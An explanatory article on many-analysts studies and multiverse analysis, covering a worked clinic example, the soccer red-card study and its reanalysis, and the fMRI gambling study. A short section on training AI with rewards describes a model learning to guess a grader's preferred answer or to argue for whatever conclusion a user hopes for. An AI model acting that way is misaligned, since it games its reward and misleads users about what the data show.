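# Many-analysts studies and the lack of a single correct interpretation of data

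## How one dataset can support several analyses, and why this matters for training AI

In a many-analysts study, several teams independently analyse the same dataset to answer the same question. The teams usually reach different estimates and sometimes opposite conclusions, even when nobody has made a mistake. Researchers have run such studies on soccer referees, brain scans, immigration and financial markets, at first with human teams and more recently with AI agents that carry out the analysis from raw data to written conclusion. The results affect how much readers should trust a single published analysis. They also matter to developers who train AI models to do research, because the developers have to score a model's work, which is hard when several answers are defensible.

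### Ten patients

Even a dataset of ten numbers can support several analyses. Suppose a clinic treats five patients, leaves five untreated as controls, and scores everyone's recovery, with higher scores being better. The treated patients score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, and the controls score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

| Choice | Treated | Controls | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare means | 10 | 5 | +5 | How much recovery does the treatment add per patient, averaged over everyone? |
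| Compare medians (the middle scores) | 3 | 5 | -2 | How does the middle treated patient compare with the middle untreated one? |
| Compare means without the 40 | 2.5 | 5 | -2.5 | What is the average difference if the 40 is an error, or that patient does not belong in the study? |

The arithmetic is right in every row. A clinic that cares about total recovery across all its patients should look at the means, because they count one unusually large recovery in full. Someone who wants to know how a typical patient does has reason to prefer the medians. Dropping the 40 makes sense if, for example, the scale stops at 10 and somebody mistyped. The analyst can't tell from the ten numbers whether that happened, and has to ask the clinic or make an assumption.

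An *estimand* is the exact quantity an analyst wants to estimate, stated before choosing any method. "The difference in mean score between treated and untreated patients" is an estimand, while "Does the treatment work?" is too vague to be one. The analysts who compared means and medians had different estimands, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. As Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, there is no reason to expect different research questions to have the same answer. By contrast, an analyst who drops the 40 as a typing error wants the same quantity as the one who kept it, but they disagree about whether the 40 is an error.

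A *fork* is a point in an analysis where two or more choices are defensible, and a *specification* is one complete path through the forks, which yields one estimate. The patient data have two forks (mean or median, keep or drop the 40) and so four specifications. The one missing from the table, medians without the 40, also gives -2.5. The number of specifications grows quickly as forks are added. In *Multicurious*, a guide to this kind of work, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) count 36 in an example with three ways to measure a variable, two ways to process the data, three models and two methods of estimation. They call a specification defensible if a researcher could reasonably defend it in peer review as the only analysis of the data. They apply this test to the whole specification because choices that are fine separately can combine badly, as when a researcher uses an aggressive rule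 to remove outliers from a small sample and then fits a complex model.

The *standard error* estimates how much a result would typically vary if the clinic had enrolled different patients. For a difference in means, it is the square root of s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂, where s² is the variance of the scores in a group and n is the number of patients in it. With all ten patients, the standard error is about 7.5, which is larger than the difference of +5; without the score of 40, it is about 0.96. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the treatment did nothing and the other assumptions of the test held. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. A standard t-test gives a p-value of roughly 0.5 for the +5 and roughly 0.04 for the -2.5, so removing one patient changes the result from a non-significant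 benefit to a significant harm.

When the outcome is yes or no, analysts often report an *odds ratio*, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If a score of 4 or more counts as recovery, two of the five treated patients recover (odds of 2 to 3), as do four of the five controls (odds of 4 to 1). The odds ratio is 2/3 divided by 4, or about 0.17.

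*Dispersion* is how much estimates from different analysts vary when they use the same data. For the clinic, the estimates range from -2.5 to +5. More patients would shrink the standard error but would not necessarily reduce dispersion, because a median and a mean can differ even in a sample of a million.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness

People often use "reproducibility," "robustness" and "replicability" interchangeably, and the mix-up matters because many-analysts studies test only robustness. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* distinguishes reproducibility from robustness by whether the analysis changes. *Reproducing* a result means asking the same question with the same data and the same analysis, such as running the clinic's code again to see whether it gives +5. A result is *robust* if it survives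 other justifiable analyses of the same data. *Replicating* a result means asking the same question with new data, so the clinic would need ten more patients.

Attempts to reproduce published results often fail, even though the task sounds simple. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 papers and found that only 144 had available data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that, for 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal, independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Many of the problems arose in cleaning data, excluding observations and constructing variables, which are also steps where analysts can make many different choices.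 Replication has a mixed record too. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) found a significant result in the original direction for 151 of 274 published claims.

A result can pass both of those tests without being robust. The clinic's +5 reproduces every time. If the treatment really does produce a dramatic cure in one patient in five, a comparison of means will probably replicate in a large new sample, but a comparison of medians will still give the opposite result.

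### From two farmers to the multiverse

Economists were arguing about this long before the first many-analysts studies. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) imagined a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and credits the droppings, while another farmer uses the same data to credit the shade. Leamer described the uncertainty in such an estimate as the sum of two parts, S + M. S is the sampling uncertainty that a standard error measures, and it shrinks as the sample grows. M is the uncertainty about whether the model is right, which a larger sample does not reduce. The data contain no information about the size of M, so the researcher has to judge it from outside the data. In Leamer's example, a room of volunteers measures a coin's width with rulers and gets 1.325 millimetres, with a standard error of 0.013. Adding three more rooms of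 volunteers would halve the standard error but leave M unchanged, so it would be more sensible to buy a micrometer.

Leamer then applied this to the question of whether executions deter murder, using data from 44 American states around 1950. He used regression, which fits an equation predicting an outcome from several variables at once, to estimate the effect of one variable with the others (the *control variables*, or covariates) held fixed. With every variable in the equation, each execution appeared to prevent about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. Leamer imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables had to stay in and which were doubtful, and worked out the most extreme estimates each could reach. Two of them always found deterrence. The other three could also find that executions increased murders, and across all five the estimates ran from nearly 29 murders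 prevented per execution to about 12 added. Leamer judged any inference from these data too fragile to believe, and wanted researchers to report how their conclusions change with their assumptions. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*, the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later replied that Leamer was right about the problem but not necessarily about the solution. They put more faith in better research designs.

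Psychologists came to the problem through false positives, meaning significant results where no effect exists. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the many small decisions a researcher makes while collecting and analysing data *researcher degrees of freedom*. They simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect and counted how often at least one permissible analysis came out significant, which should happen 5% of the time. Letting the researcher choose between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding the option to collect a few more participants when the first test failed raised it to 14.4%. Adding the option to control for gender raised it to 30.9%, and adding the option to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment on 20 students and reported, with p = 0.04, that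 listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

That demonstration relies on somebody trying several analyses and keeping the one that works. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem can arise even when a researcher tries only one. A researcher might expect Democrats to do better on a mathematics test when the problems concern health care, and Republicans when they concern the military. Finding the pattern only among men would fit the theory, perhaps because men are more ideological, but so would finding it only among women, perhaps because women are more sensitive to context. The researcher looks at the data, sees one sensible analysis and runs one test. In Gelman and Loken's notation, this test is T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices, which here depends on y. The usual p-value is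 valid for T(y; φ), where the choices are fixed in advance. An honest analyst who ran a single test can therefore report a p-value that is much weaker evidence than it seems, and may sincerely deny having searched for a significant result.

In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed the *multiverse analysis*, in which a researcher lists the reasonable options for each analytic choice, runs every specification in the chosen set and reports all the results. These are often displayed as a *specification curve*, which plots the estimates in order of size and shows the choices behind each one below. Steegen and colleagues tested the method on a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. The original analysis of the first sample gave p = 0.012. They varied choices such as which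 days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" counts as single, and only 7 of the resulting 120 versions of the data gave a significant effect. In the second sample, 88 of 210 versions did, and much depended on how the "dating" answer was classified, an ambiguity that a better questionnaire would have avoided.

Multiverses have since grown to thousands and even billions of specifications. Rohrer and colleagues warn against treating these as votes, because they are neither independent nor equally likely to be right. Three of the four specifications for the ten patients show harm, but two of those three share the decision to drop the 40. Modrák (2026) is harsher, arguing in *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt* that the method lets researchers avoid responsibility for a conclusion and gives others a way to cast doubt on findings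 they dislike. Modrák would judge a multiverse by its worst specification and count large size as a weakness. That seems a useful corrective, because a careless list of options can easily make a sound result look unreliable.

In a many-analysts study, the organisers give several teams the same data and question, and each team chooses its own specification, usually without seeing what the others do. The results therefore reflect the choices trained analysts actually make, including some that a researcher designing a multiverse analysis would not have listed. They also show how analysts turn an estimate into a *conclusion*, the verbal claim that readers remember. But teams differ in many choices at once, so it is hard to tell which choice moved the estimate, whereas a multiverse analysis can change one choice and hold the rest fixed. Teams may also interpret the question differently and pursue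 different estimands. Rohrer and colleagues consider this a serious flaw if the aim is to answer the research question, but a finding if the aim is to learn how researchers work.

### What a reward can check

Developers train many AI models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. The model therefore tends to do more of whatever the grader favours, including things the developers never intended to favour. Mathematics and programming suit this method because automatic checks are often available. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof, and a test suite can check whether code works as required. These checks can miss errors, since a faulty program can pass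 weak tests, but they do not depend on how persuasive the answer is.

No such check covers a whole written interpretation of data, but parts of the checking can be automated, especially reproduction. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), a language model reran the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A similar program could confirm that the clinic's means differ by +5, but not that the mean was the right thing to compare or that the treatment works. A grader with +5 in its answer key would penalize a careful analyst who had good reason to report the medians, and over many rounds would teach the model to guess which analysis the key's author preferred. A grader that accepted any well-argued answer would let the model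 pick whichever sign the user hoped for and argue for it well.

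## Soccer referees and skin tone: 29 teams and an unclear question

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention with *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018). They gave 29 teams the same data and asked them all whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. Referees show it for serious offences such as violent tackles, but they often have to judge whether a foul was deliberate, which leaves room for prejudice. Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players get significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant relationship. Three years later the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data and argued that the teams had disagreed mainly because they were answering different questions.

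### The data and the teams

The organisers obtained records from a sports statistics company on all 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and on the 3,147 referees those players had met in their careers up to June 2014. Each of the 146,028 rows covers one player and one referee, with the number of matches they shared and the number of yellow and red cards the referee gave the player. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone from photographs, which were available for 1,586 players. They used a five-point scale from very light to very dark and agreed closely (correlation 0.92). The organisers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so an odds ratio in this study compares players at the darkest end with players at the lightest.

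The organisers advertised the project on Twitter, on academic blogs and by word of mouth. Thirty-three teams submitted a first analysis, and 29 of them, with 61 analysts in total, finished the project. The team leaders worked in 13 countries and in fields ranging from psychology and economics to linguistics. Thirty-eight of the analysts held a doctorate, and 24 had published on statistics or research methods. The analysts also had less reason than usual to hunt for a significant result, since publication didn't depend on finding one.

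Each team chose and ran its own analysis without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then circulated descriptions of the methods, without the results, and asked the analysts to comment on at least three of them and rate their confidence in each. Each team received feedback from about five others on average, and could revise its analysis before submitting a final report. The teams then saw one another's results and debated them by email. In a last round, analysts who knew a particular technique checked the teams that had used it against a list of seven possible statistical problems. Journal reviewers rarely work with the data behind an article, so in that respect these analyses were scrutinised more closely than most published ones.

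During the email debate, one team leader noticed that controlling for a player's club and league might be producing some of the non-significant results. The dataset gives only the club and league at the time of collection, while the red cards cover whole careers. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to keep. The analysts had spent months on the same data but could not agree on which analyses were defensible. One of them, Molden, objected strongly that using the variables was a major mistake and not a defensible choice, because between 150 and 200 players per league move each year.

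### The spread of results

The teams' methods ranged from simple linear regression to Bayesian clustering, and they used 21 different combinations of control variables. All of them accounted for how many matches a player had played under a referee, and three controlled for nothing else. The player's position was the only other control that more than half the teams used.

The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, and no team found an odds ratio significantly below 1. Most of the estimates were closer together than the range suggests, with 19 of the 29 between 1.2 and 1.5 and only two above 1.71. The highest, 2.93, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which includes large effects in either direction. The organisers obtained the other, 2.88, by converting a model coefficient of 0.28 to an odds ratio as if it were a correlation, which is a strong assumption.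 Larger estimates were also not always the significant ones. The team with the largest estimate was among the nine that found no significant relationship, while a team with an odds ratio of 1.03 was among the twenty that found one.

Silberzahn and colleagues examined whether the analysts' prior beliefs could explain why their results differed. Before the teams got the data, their leaders rated how likely it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Those ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with the estimates the teams later reported. The correlation between the leaders' beliefs and their teams' estimates had risen to 0.43 by the final reports, so the leaders seem to have adjusted their beliefs to their results rather than the reverse. With 29 teams, though, the confidence interval for the first correlation runs from -0.25 to 0.49, so prior beliefs could still have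 had a moderate influence.

Expertise did not explain much of the variation either. The nine most qualified teams had a median odds ratio of 1.39 and the rest had 1.30, with the same dispersion in both groups. Teams whose methods were rated highly by their peers got similar answers to the others (medians of 1.31 and 1.28). The specialists' ratings in the last round were also unrelated to the size of the estimates.

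Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, dispute the finding on peer ratings. They sorted the teams by how much confidence other analysts had expressed in them and found that the odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.01 among the highest-rated teams and 0.51 among the lowest-rated. They take this as a sign that expertise reduces disagreement. Their result is compatible with what the organisers found, since good and bad analyses can centre on the same value while the bad ones vary more. But the upper confidence limits in the lowest-rated group have a standard deviation of 21, which is only possible if the group includes the team whose interval reached 78.66. That team's odds ratio of 2.93 must account for a good part of the 0.51. When the organisers compared higher-rated and lower-rated teams using a measure of dispersion that extreme values hardly affect, they found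 no such difference. Peers may well be able to spot an analysis that is about to go badly wrong, but that would not explain why the other teams differed.

### Four readings of one question

Auspurg and Brüderl think the research question was unclear, although the organisers described it as clear. They went through the teams' reports and identified at least four ways the teams had understood it.

| Reading | What the analyst wants to know | Which controls belong in the model |
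|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do dark-skinned players get more red cards than light-skinned players, for whatever reason? | None |
| Discrimination | Do referees treat players differently because of their skin tone, all else equal? | Legitimate reasons for a difference, such as position |
| Prediction | Which variables best explain who gets red cards, and is skin tone one of them? | Whatever improves the fit |
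| Exploratory | What can an unusual method find that the other teams will miss? | Anything |

Some teams said as much at the time. In correspondence that Kummerfeld and Jones quote, one analyst had "assumed that the actual question of interest" was whether players get more red cards solely because of darker skin. Another team used no controls, arguing that for a descriptive statement "it does not matter why a player ends up getting more red cards." A third thought that most of the variables should probably be included, but couldn't be sure from how the organisers had framed the question.

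Auspurg and Brüderl write the descriptive and discrimination readings as two regression equations:

Y = α + βX + ε

Y = α* + β\*X + γW + δZ + ε*

X is the player's skin tone, Y is whether he gets a red card, α is a constant and ε stands for everything the equation leaves out. The control variables are W and Z. W stands for *confounders*, which influence both X and Y. Few things influence a person's skin tone, but some variables, such as age, are correlated with it and need to be treated the same way. Age is correlated with skin tone because European leagues have taken in more dark-skinned players in recent years. Z stands for *mediators*, which lie on the path from X to Y. If skin tone affects which position a coach gives a player, and defenders commit more fouls, then position is a mediator. The descriptive estimand is β and the discrimination estimand is β\*, and they differ whenever the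 controls are related to both skin tone and red cards.

Suppose that referees ignore skin tone and send off defenders in 6 of every 1,000 matches and attackers in 2. Suppose also that 60% of dark-skinned players and 40% of light-skinned players are defenders, and the rest are attackers. Dark-skinned players will then get 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 red cards per 1,000 matches, and light-skinned players 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. So β is 0.8 red cards per 1,000 matches, while β\*, which compares players in the same position, is zero. Both numbers are correct. If coaches push dark-skinned players into defence out of prejudice, the difference of 0.8 results from discrimination by coaches, not by referees.

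Some of this appears in the real data. Centre backs and defensive midfielders got red cards in 0.56% of their matches, against 0.25% for attacking and right midfielders. In those two defensive positions, 15.2% of players had a skin-tone score of 0.75 or more, against 6.4% in the other two.

A *collider* is a variable that two others both affect, and controlling for one can create a relationship between them that doesn't otherwise exist. Six teams controlled for the number of goals a player had scored. Goals depend on scoring ability, but also on red cards, because a red card takes a player off the pitch and usually suspends him for at least the next match. Imagine two players with ten goals each, one of whom has missed several matches through suspension. The suspended player had fewer chances to score, so he is probably the better scorer. Holding goals fixed therefore tends to match players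 who have red cards with weaker scorers who have none. If scoring ability also varies with skin tone, the model will show a link between skin tone and red cards even if referees are fair. Anyone measuring discrimination therefore has to leave goals out, though someone who only wants to predict red cards can include them if they improve the fit.

### One question, 486 models

The obvious test of this explanation is to sort the 29 teams by the question they answered and check whether the estimates within each group agree. Auspurg and Brüderl decided against this because most teams had not stated their question. They could identify only ten teams that had certainly asked about discrimination. Those teams' estimates had a median of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with a standard deviation of 0.45 for all 29 teams.

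Instead, they picked the discrimination reading themselves and ran a multiverse analysis of it. They turned the data into 371,813 records, each covering one player in one match, and used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. They then varied the controls:

- age, height and weight, each either left out, entered as it is, or entered together with its square (3 × 3 × 3);
- position, left out or divided into 5 or 12 categories (× 3);
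- the player's club, the country of his league, or neither (× 3);
- the share of matches won, in or out (× 2).

That makes 486 models. They left out goals as a likely collider, and the referee's identity because they saw no reason why players of different skin tones would end up with different referees.

The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was only 0.06. All 486 estimates were above 1. They formed two clusters, around 1.2 and 1.3, separated mostly by whether the model included the disputed club variable, which lowered the odds ratio by 0.12 on average. Auspurg and Brüderl concluded that social scientists can get consistent answers if they start from a precise question and think carefully about causes. They also pointed to Young and Stewart's reanalysis, which allowed many more kinds of model and produced a similar distribution.

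The 486 models gave similar estimates of the effect's size, but not all of the estimates were statistically significant. 68% were, nearly the same share as among the original teams (69%). A researcher who picked one of these models at random and reported only whether the result was significant would have about a one-in-three chance of reporting no significant effect.

The comparison between 0.06 and 0.45 also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Most of the 0.45 comes from the two extreme estimates. Without them, the standard deviation of the remaining 27 is about 0.18, which is still three times as large as 0.06. A bigger problem is that some of the 486 models have no control variables and therefore, as Auspurg and Brüderl note, answer the descriptive question. Since all the estimates are close together, it evidently makes little difference in these data whether an analyst estimates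 β or β\*. The choice between the two most natural readings of the question therefore cannot explain why the teams' results differed so much. The prediction and exploratory readings might explain it, through colliders and unorthodox methods, but the multiverse analysis leaves these out, so it can't be used to judge how much they contributed.

### Evidence from a clearer question

Epidemiology provides better evidence that differing estimands can drive disagreement. Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, asked 16 groups whether marital status influences the incidence of cardiovascular disease, comparing people who had never married with married people living with their partner. All the groups used the same large European survey, which interviews older people every two years. The organisers tried to make the question clear by using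 "influence" to mean a causal effect, and "incidence" to mean that analysts should follow healthy people over time and count new cases.

The estimates still ranged from 0.72 to 1.31, so some groups found a lower risk among the never-married and others a higher one. Ten groups followed people over time, and their estimates ran from 0.95 to 1.31. The other six compared people at a single point in time, at least in part, and got 0.72 to 1.02. When one team changed only this choice, keeping the definitions, controls and type of regression the same, the relative risk was 0.76 at a single point in time and 1.10 over time. Switching among all the groups' sets of controls moved the estimate only between 1.10 and 1.16.

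Kowall and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because never-married men are more likely than married men to die after a heart attack or stroke. A survey at a single point in time can only interview survivors, so it misses many of the men who died and makes the never-married look healthier. A study that follows people over time instead counts new heart attacks and strokes.

This supports Auspurg and Brüderl more directly than their own reanalysis does, because it isolates the effect of changing the estimand. It also shows that careful wording may not be enough. Some of the groups may have understood the question but chosen the simpler comparison because the survey is complicated and about half the participants had no recorded age at marriage or at diagnosis.

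### Who decides what the question is?

Auspurg and Brüderl chose the discrimination reading because they found it the most interesting for sociologists and supposed that the organisers had it in mind too. Their guess is reasonable, since the organisers introduced the study with research on prejudice. But the organisers also said that the data could not identify causal relations, and a team that accepted this had good reason to choose the descriptive reading.

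Choosing which models are admissible also takes judgement. Auspurg and Brüderl kept the club variable in their set although they suspected it might be a collider, and Molden would have removed it. In a later dispute about political science data, Auspurg argued for testing a result only against a small set of justified models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer in *Reply to Auspurg* that researchers disagree about which models are justified, so an analyst who narrows the set first may be assuming away the uncertainty that the exercise should measure. In their own four cases, changing the outcome measure or the sample moved the results far more than changing the controls did. The soccer multiverse hardly varied the outcome measure or the sample, so some of its consistency may come from holding them fixed.

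One can also object that the organisers had no duty to remove the ambiguity. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) defend their own many-analysts study on immigration by saying that they set out to recreate a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. If researchers routinely turn vague hypotheses into different estimands without noticing, a study that lets them do so measures something real that a sharper question would have hidden.

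Auspurg and Brüderl agree that many published articles never define what they are estimating, but they think the soccer project exaggerated the problem. An ordinary article at least has a theory section from which readers can infer the kind of question, and strict peer review would have stopped some of the stranger analyses. Several teams said they would never have submitted their results to a journal. In *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science* (2024), Auspurg and Brüderl extend the criticism to later many-analysts studies, which they consider too pessimistic when the organisers have not identified where the variation comes from.

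Whether the differing readings are a flaw or a finding depends on what the study is for. A follow-up project by Silberzahn and colleagues, on gender and status in intellectual debates, gives some indication of how much the wording matters. They let the analysts decide how to measure the main concepts, and the estimates varied much more, with some teams finding significant effects in opposite directions.

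### Consistent and possibly wrong

Auspurg and Brüderl do not claim that their 486 models show how referees behave. All of the models use the same few variables, so if the data lack an important variable, every estimate can be wrong in the same direction. Matches played, for example, is only a rough measure of time on the pitch, and the dataset does not record how often a player commits fouls.

The bias from omitting a mediator is the strength of its relationship with skin tone multiplied by the strength of its effect on red cards. In the invented example with defenders and attackers, the share of defenders differs by 0.2 and defenders get 4 more red cards per 1,000 matches than attackers, so leaving out position causes a bias of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 red cards per 1,000 matches. Analysts can't calculate this product for an unmeasured variable, but they can work out how large it would need to be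 to change the result. Auspurg and Brüderl did this for a model with an odds ratio of 1.29 and a p-value of 0.019. A missing variable with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would make the result non-significant. Some of the measured variables, such as weight, came close to that strength, so an unmeasured one could plausibly reach it.

They conclude that the effect would probably vanish with better data. The calculation shows only that the result's significance is fragile, not that the effect is zero. It finds the point at which the result would stop being significant, and the result was already fairly close to that threshold. With the same standard error, an odds ratio of about 1.24 would not be significant.

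The yellow cards give a separate reason for doubt. Referees show yellow cards as a warning, often in ambiguous situations, and far more often than red ones, so one would expect any prejudice to show up there too. But darker-skinned players get slightly fewer yellow cards (odds ratio 0.94 with position held fixed, confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). The possibility that prejudiced referees show dark-skinned players a red card where others would get a yellow does not explain this very well. The players averaged about 27 yellow cards and 0.9 red cards each, so 6% fewer yellow cards is more than one and a half cards per player, while 30% more red cards is only about a quarter of a card. Auspurg and Brüderl add that the yellow-card result is open to the same doubt about unmeasured variables.

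The analysts were more cautious than their significance tests might suggest. When Silberzahn and colleagues surveyed them at the end, 78% agreed that the relationship was positive and that its cause was unknown. Average agreement with that statement was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.4 for the statement that referee bias was the likely cause.

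## Brain scans and gambling: 70 teams and a yes-or-no threshold

The soccer teams could read their question in several ways. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine more specific hypotheses, each naming a brain region, a group of participants and the direction of the effect. The teams still split on most of them. But the maps of brain activity behind their answers were often similar, so some of the disagreement appeared only when teams turned continuous numbers into a yes or a no.

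### The gambles and the hypotheses

The scans came from 108 people who decided whether to accept each of a series of gambles, with a 50% chance of winning one amount and a 50% chance of losing another. Earlier experiments suggested that activity rises with the potential gain in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low behind the forehead, and in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain. Researchers disagreed about whether activity in these regions falls as the potential loss grows, or whether it rises instead in a region linked to negative emotion, such as the amygdala.

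The earlier experiments had also used different ranges of bets, which might explain their conflicting results, so the organisers tried both. Half the participants saw bets where the potential losses were half the size of the gains, and the rest saw bets where losses and gains came from the same range. This gave eight hypotheses, shown here with the share of teams that answered yes to each.

| Predicted effect | Losses half the size of gains | Losses and gains in the same range |
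|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with the potential gain | 37.1% (hypothesis 1) | 21.4% (hypothesis 2) |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with the potential gain | 22.9% (hypothesis 3) | 32.9% (hypothesis 4) |
| vmPFC activity falls as the potential loss grows | 84.3% (hypothesis 5) | 32.9% (hypothesis 6) |
| Amygdala activity rises with the potential loss | 5.7% (hypothesis 7) | 5.7% (hypothesis 8) |

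Hypothesis 9 was that the amygdala responds more strongly to losses in the same-range group than in the other, and 5.7% of teams supported it. On average across the hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. The maximum possible is 50%, so the organisers describe this as about midway between complete agreement and random answers. The number of dissenting teams ranged from 4 out of 70 on each amygdala hypothesis to 26 on hypothesis 1. Even four dissenting teams matter, because a researcher who wanted a significant result could have found a pipeline that produced one for any of the nine hypotheses.

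All but one of the teams had published fMRI research. They had up to 100 days to analyse the data, and the organisers told them to work as they would in their own laboratories. For each hypothesis, a team submitted its yes-or-no answer, its confidence in that answer, a guess at how similar its result was to other teams', and two maps of the brain. It also submitted a detailed report of its methods. As in the soccer study, the teams had no special reason to look for significant effects.

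### From scan to verdict

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby brain cells. The images divide the brain into more than 100,000 small cubes called *voxels*. A typical analysis has five steps.

1. The analysts line up the images to correct for head movement and fit each brain to a standard template. The organisers offered a version of the data with this already done, and about half the teams used it.
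2. They smooth the images by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, which reduces noise but blurs detail. The width of this averaging ranged from 0 to 9 millimetres across teams.
3. They fit a statistical model at every voxel to estimate how activity changes with the potential gain and loss. Dividing each estimate by its standard error gives a *z-statistic*, and the z-statistics for the whole brain make up the *unthresholded map*. Teams differed in what else they put in the model, such as head movement or how quickly the participant responded.
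4. They correct for the number of tests. If the brain did not respond to the gambles at all, about 5,000 of 100,000 voxels would still pass the usual 0.05 cutoff by chance, so analysts use a stricter one. The voxels that pass make up the *thresholded map*.
5. They decide whether any of those voxels lie in the region that the hypothesis names. The vmPFC has no agreed boundary, and some teams used an atlas while others judged by eye. Two teams with identical thresholded maps could therefore give different answers.

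No two teams made all the same choices. To see which choices were associated with a yes, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues fitted a model to the answers of 64 teams. The clearest predictor was the smoothness of a team's unthresholded map. Teams with smoother maps answered yes more often. The amount of smoothing a team chose in step 2 did not significantly predict its answers, probably because other steps also affect the smoothness of the final map. For example, including head movement in a team's model tends to make the map less smooth.

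The odds of a yes also depended on software, and were 6.69 times as high for teams that used FSL as for teams that used SPM. Teams said yes more often if they corrected for multiple tests with standard formulas rather than by reshuffling the data. But when the organisers checked these results by resampling the teams, only the effect of smoothness was consistent, and it was small. Smoothness added 0.04 to a measure of how well the model fitted the answers, while the hypothesis being tested added 0.35. Region boundaries may also have mattered, but the teams drew them in too many ways to test this.

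### Similar maps, different answers

The teams' thresholded maps had little in common. For hypothesis 1, the number of active voxels ranged from zero to 118,181. For each pair of teams, the organisers measured what share of the voxels that either team marked as active were marked by both. The median was between 0% and 6%, depending on the hypothesis.

The unthresholded maps were much more alike. For hypothesis 1, 50 of the 64 teams formed a group whose maps had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. Yet 38% of those teams answered yes and 62% answered no, almost the same split as among all the teams.

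To see how this can happen, suppose a region has four voxels, and a team answers yes if any of them has a z-statistic above 3.1.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 3.20 | Yes |
| Team B | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 | No |
| Team C | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 | No |

If the standard error is 0.10 for both A and B, their estimates at voxel 4 are 0.32 and 0.30. The difference is a fifth of a standard error, but A reports an effect and B does not. B and C both report no effect, although B's evidence is nearly twice as strong. Each pair of maps has a correlation of exactly 1, because B's numbers are 15/16 of A's and C's are half of A's. As Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues point out in their supplement, correlation measures whether two maps have the same pattern, regardless of how strong that pattern is.

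Applying the same cutoff and regions to every team's unthresholded map didn't bring the teams much closer to agreement, which suggests that differences in those choices weren't the main reason they disagreed. The organisers tried two cutoffs. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, the share of teams in the minority was 19% with the first cutoff and 25% with the second, compared with 20% for the teams' own answers. For hypothesis 2, 21% of teams had answered yes, but one cutoff gave 39% and the other 77%. A shared cutoff can't reconcile A with C, or even A with B if it falls between 3.0 and 3.2.

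*Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that the teams mostly found similar patterns of differing strength, and that most people misread the study by citing it as evidence that fMRI results vary wildly. It illustrates this with nine teams' maps for hypothesis 1. Most of the maps look alike when the weaker results are shown faintly. When everything below the cutoff is hidden, as is usual in published figures, several maps are nearly empty and the teams seem to disagree.

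They also show how unstable a thresholded map can be even when the analysis stays the same. They removed participants one at a time from a group of 47 and counted the clusters of significant voxels. Removing a single participant reduced the number of clusters by 25% in one case and increased it by 18% in another. The maps that included weaker results barely changed. This is a good argument for publishing unthresholded maps, which Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also recommend. It is also relevant to whether training should reward estimates or yes-or-no verdicts.

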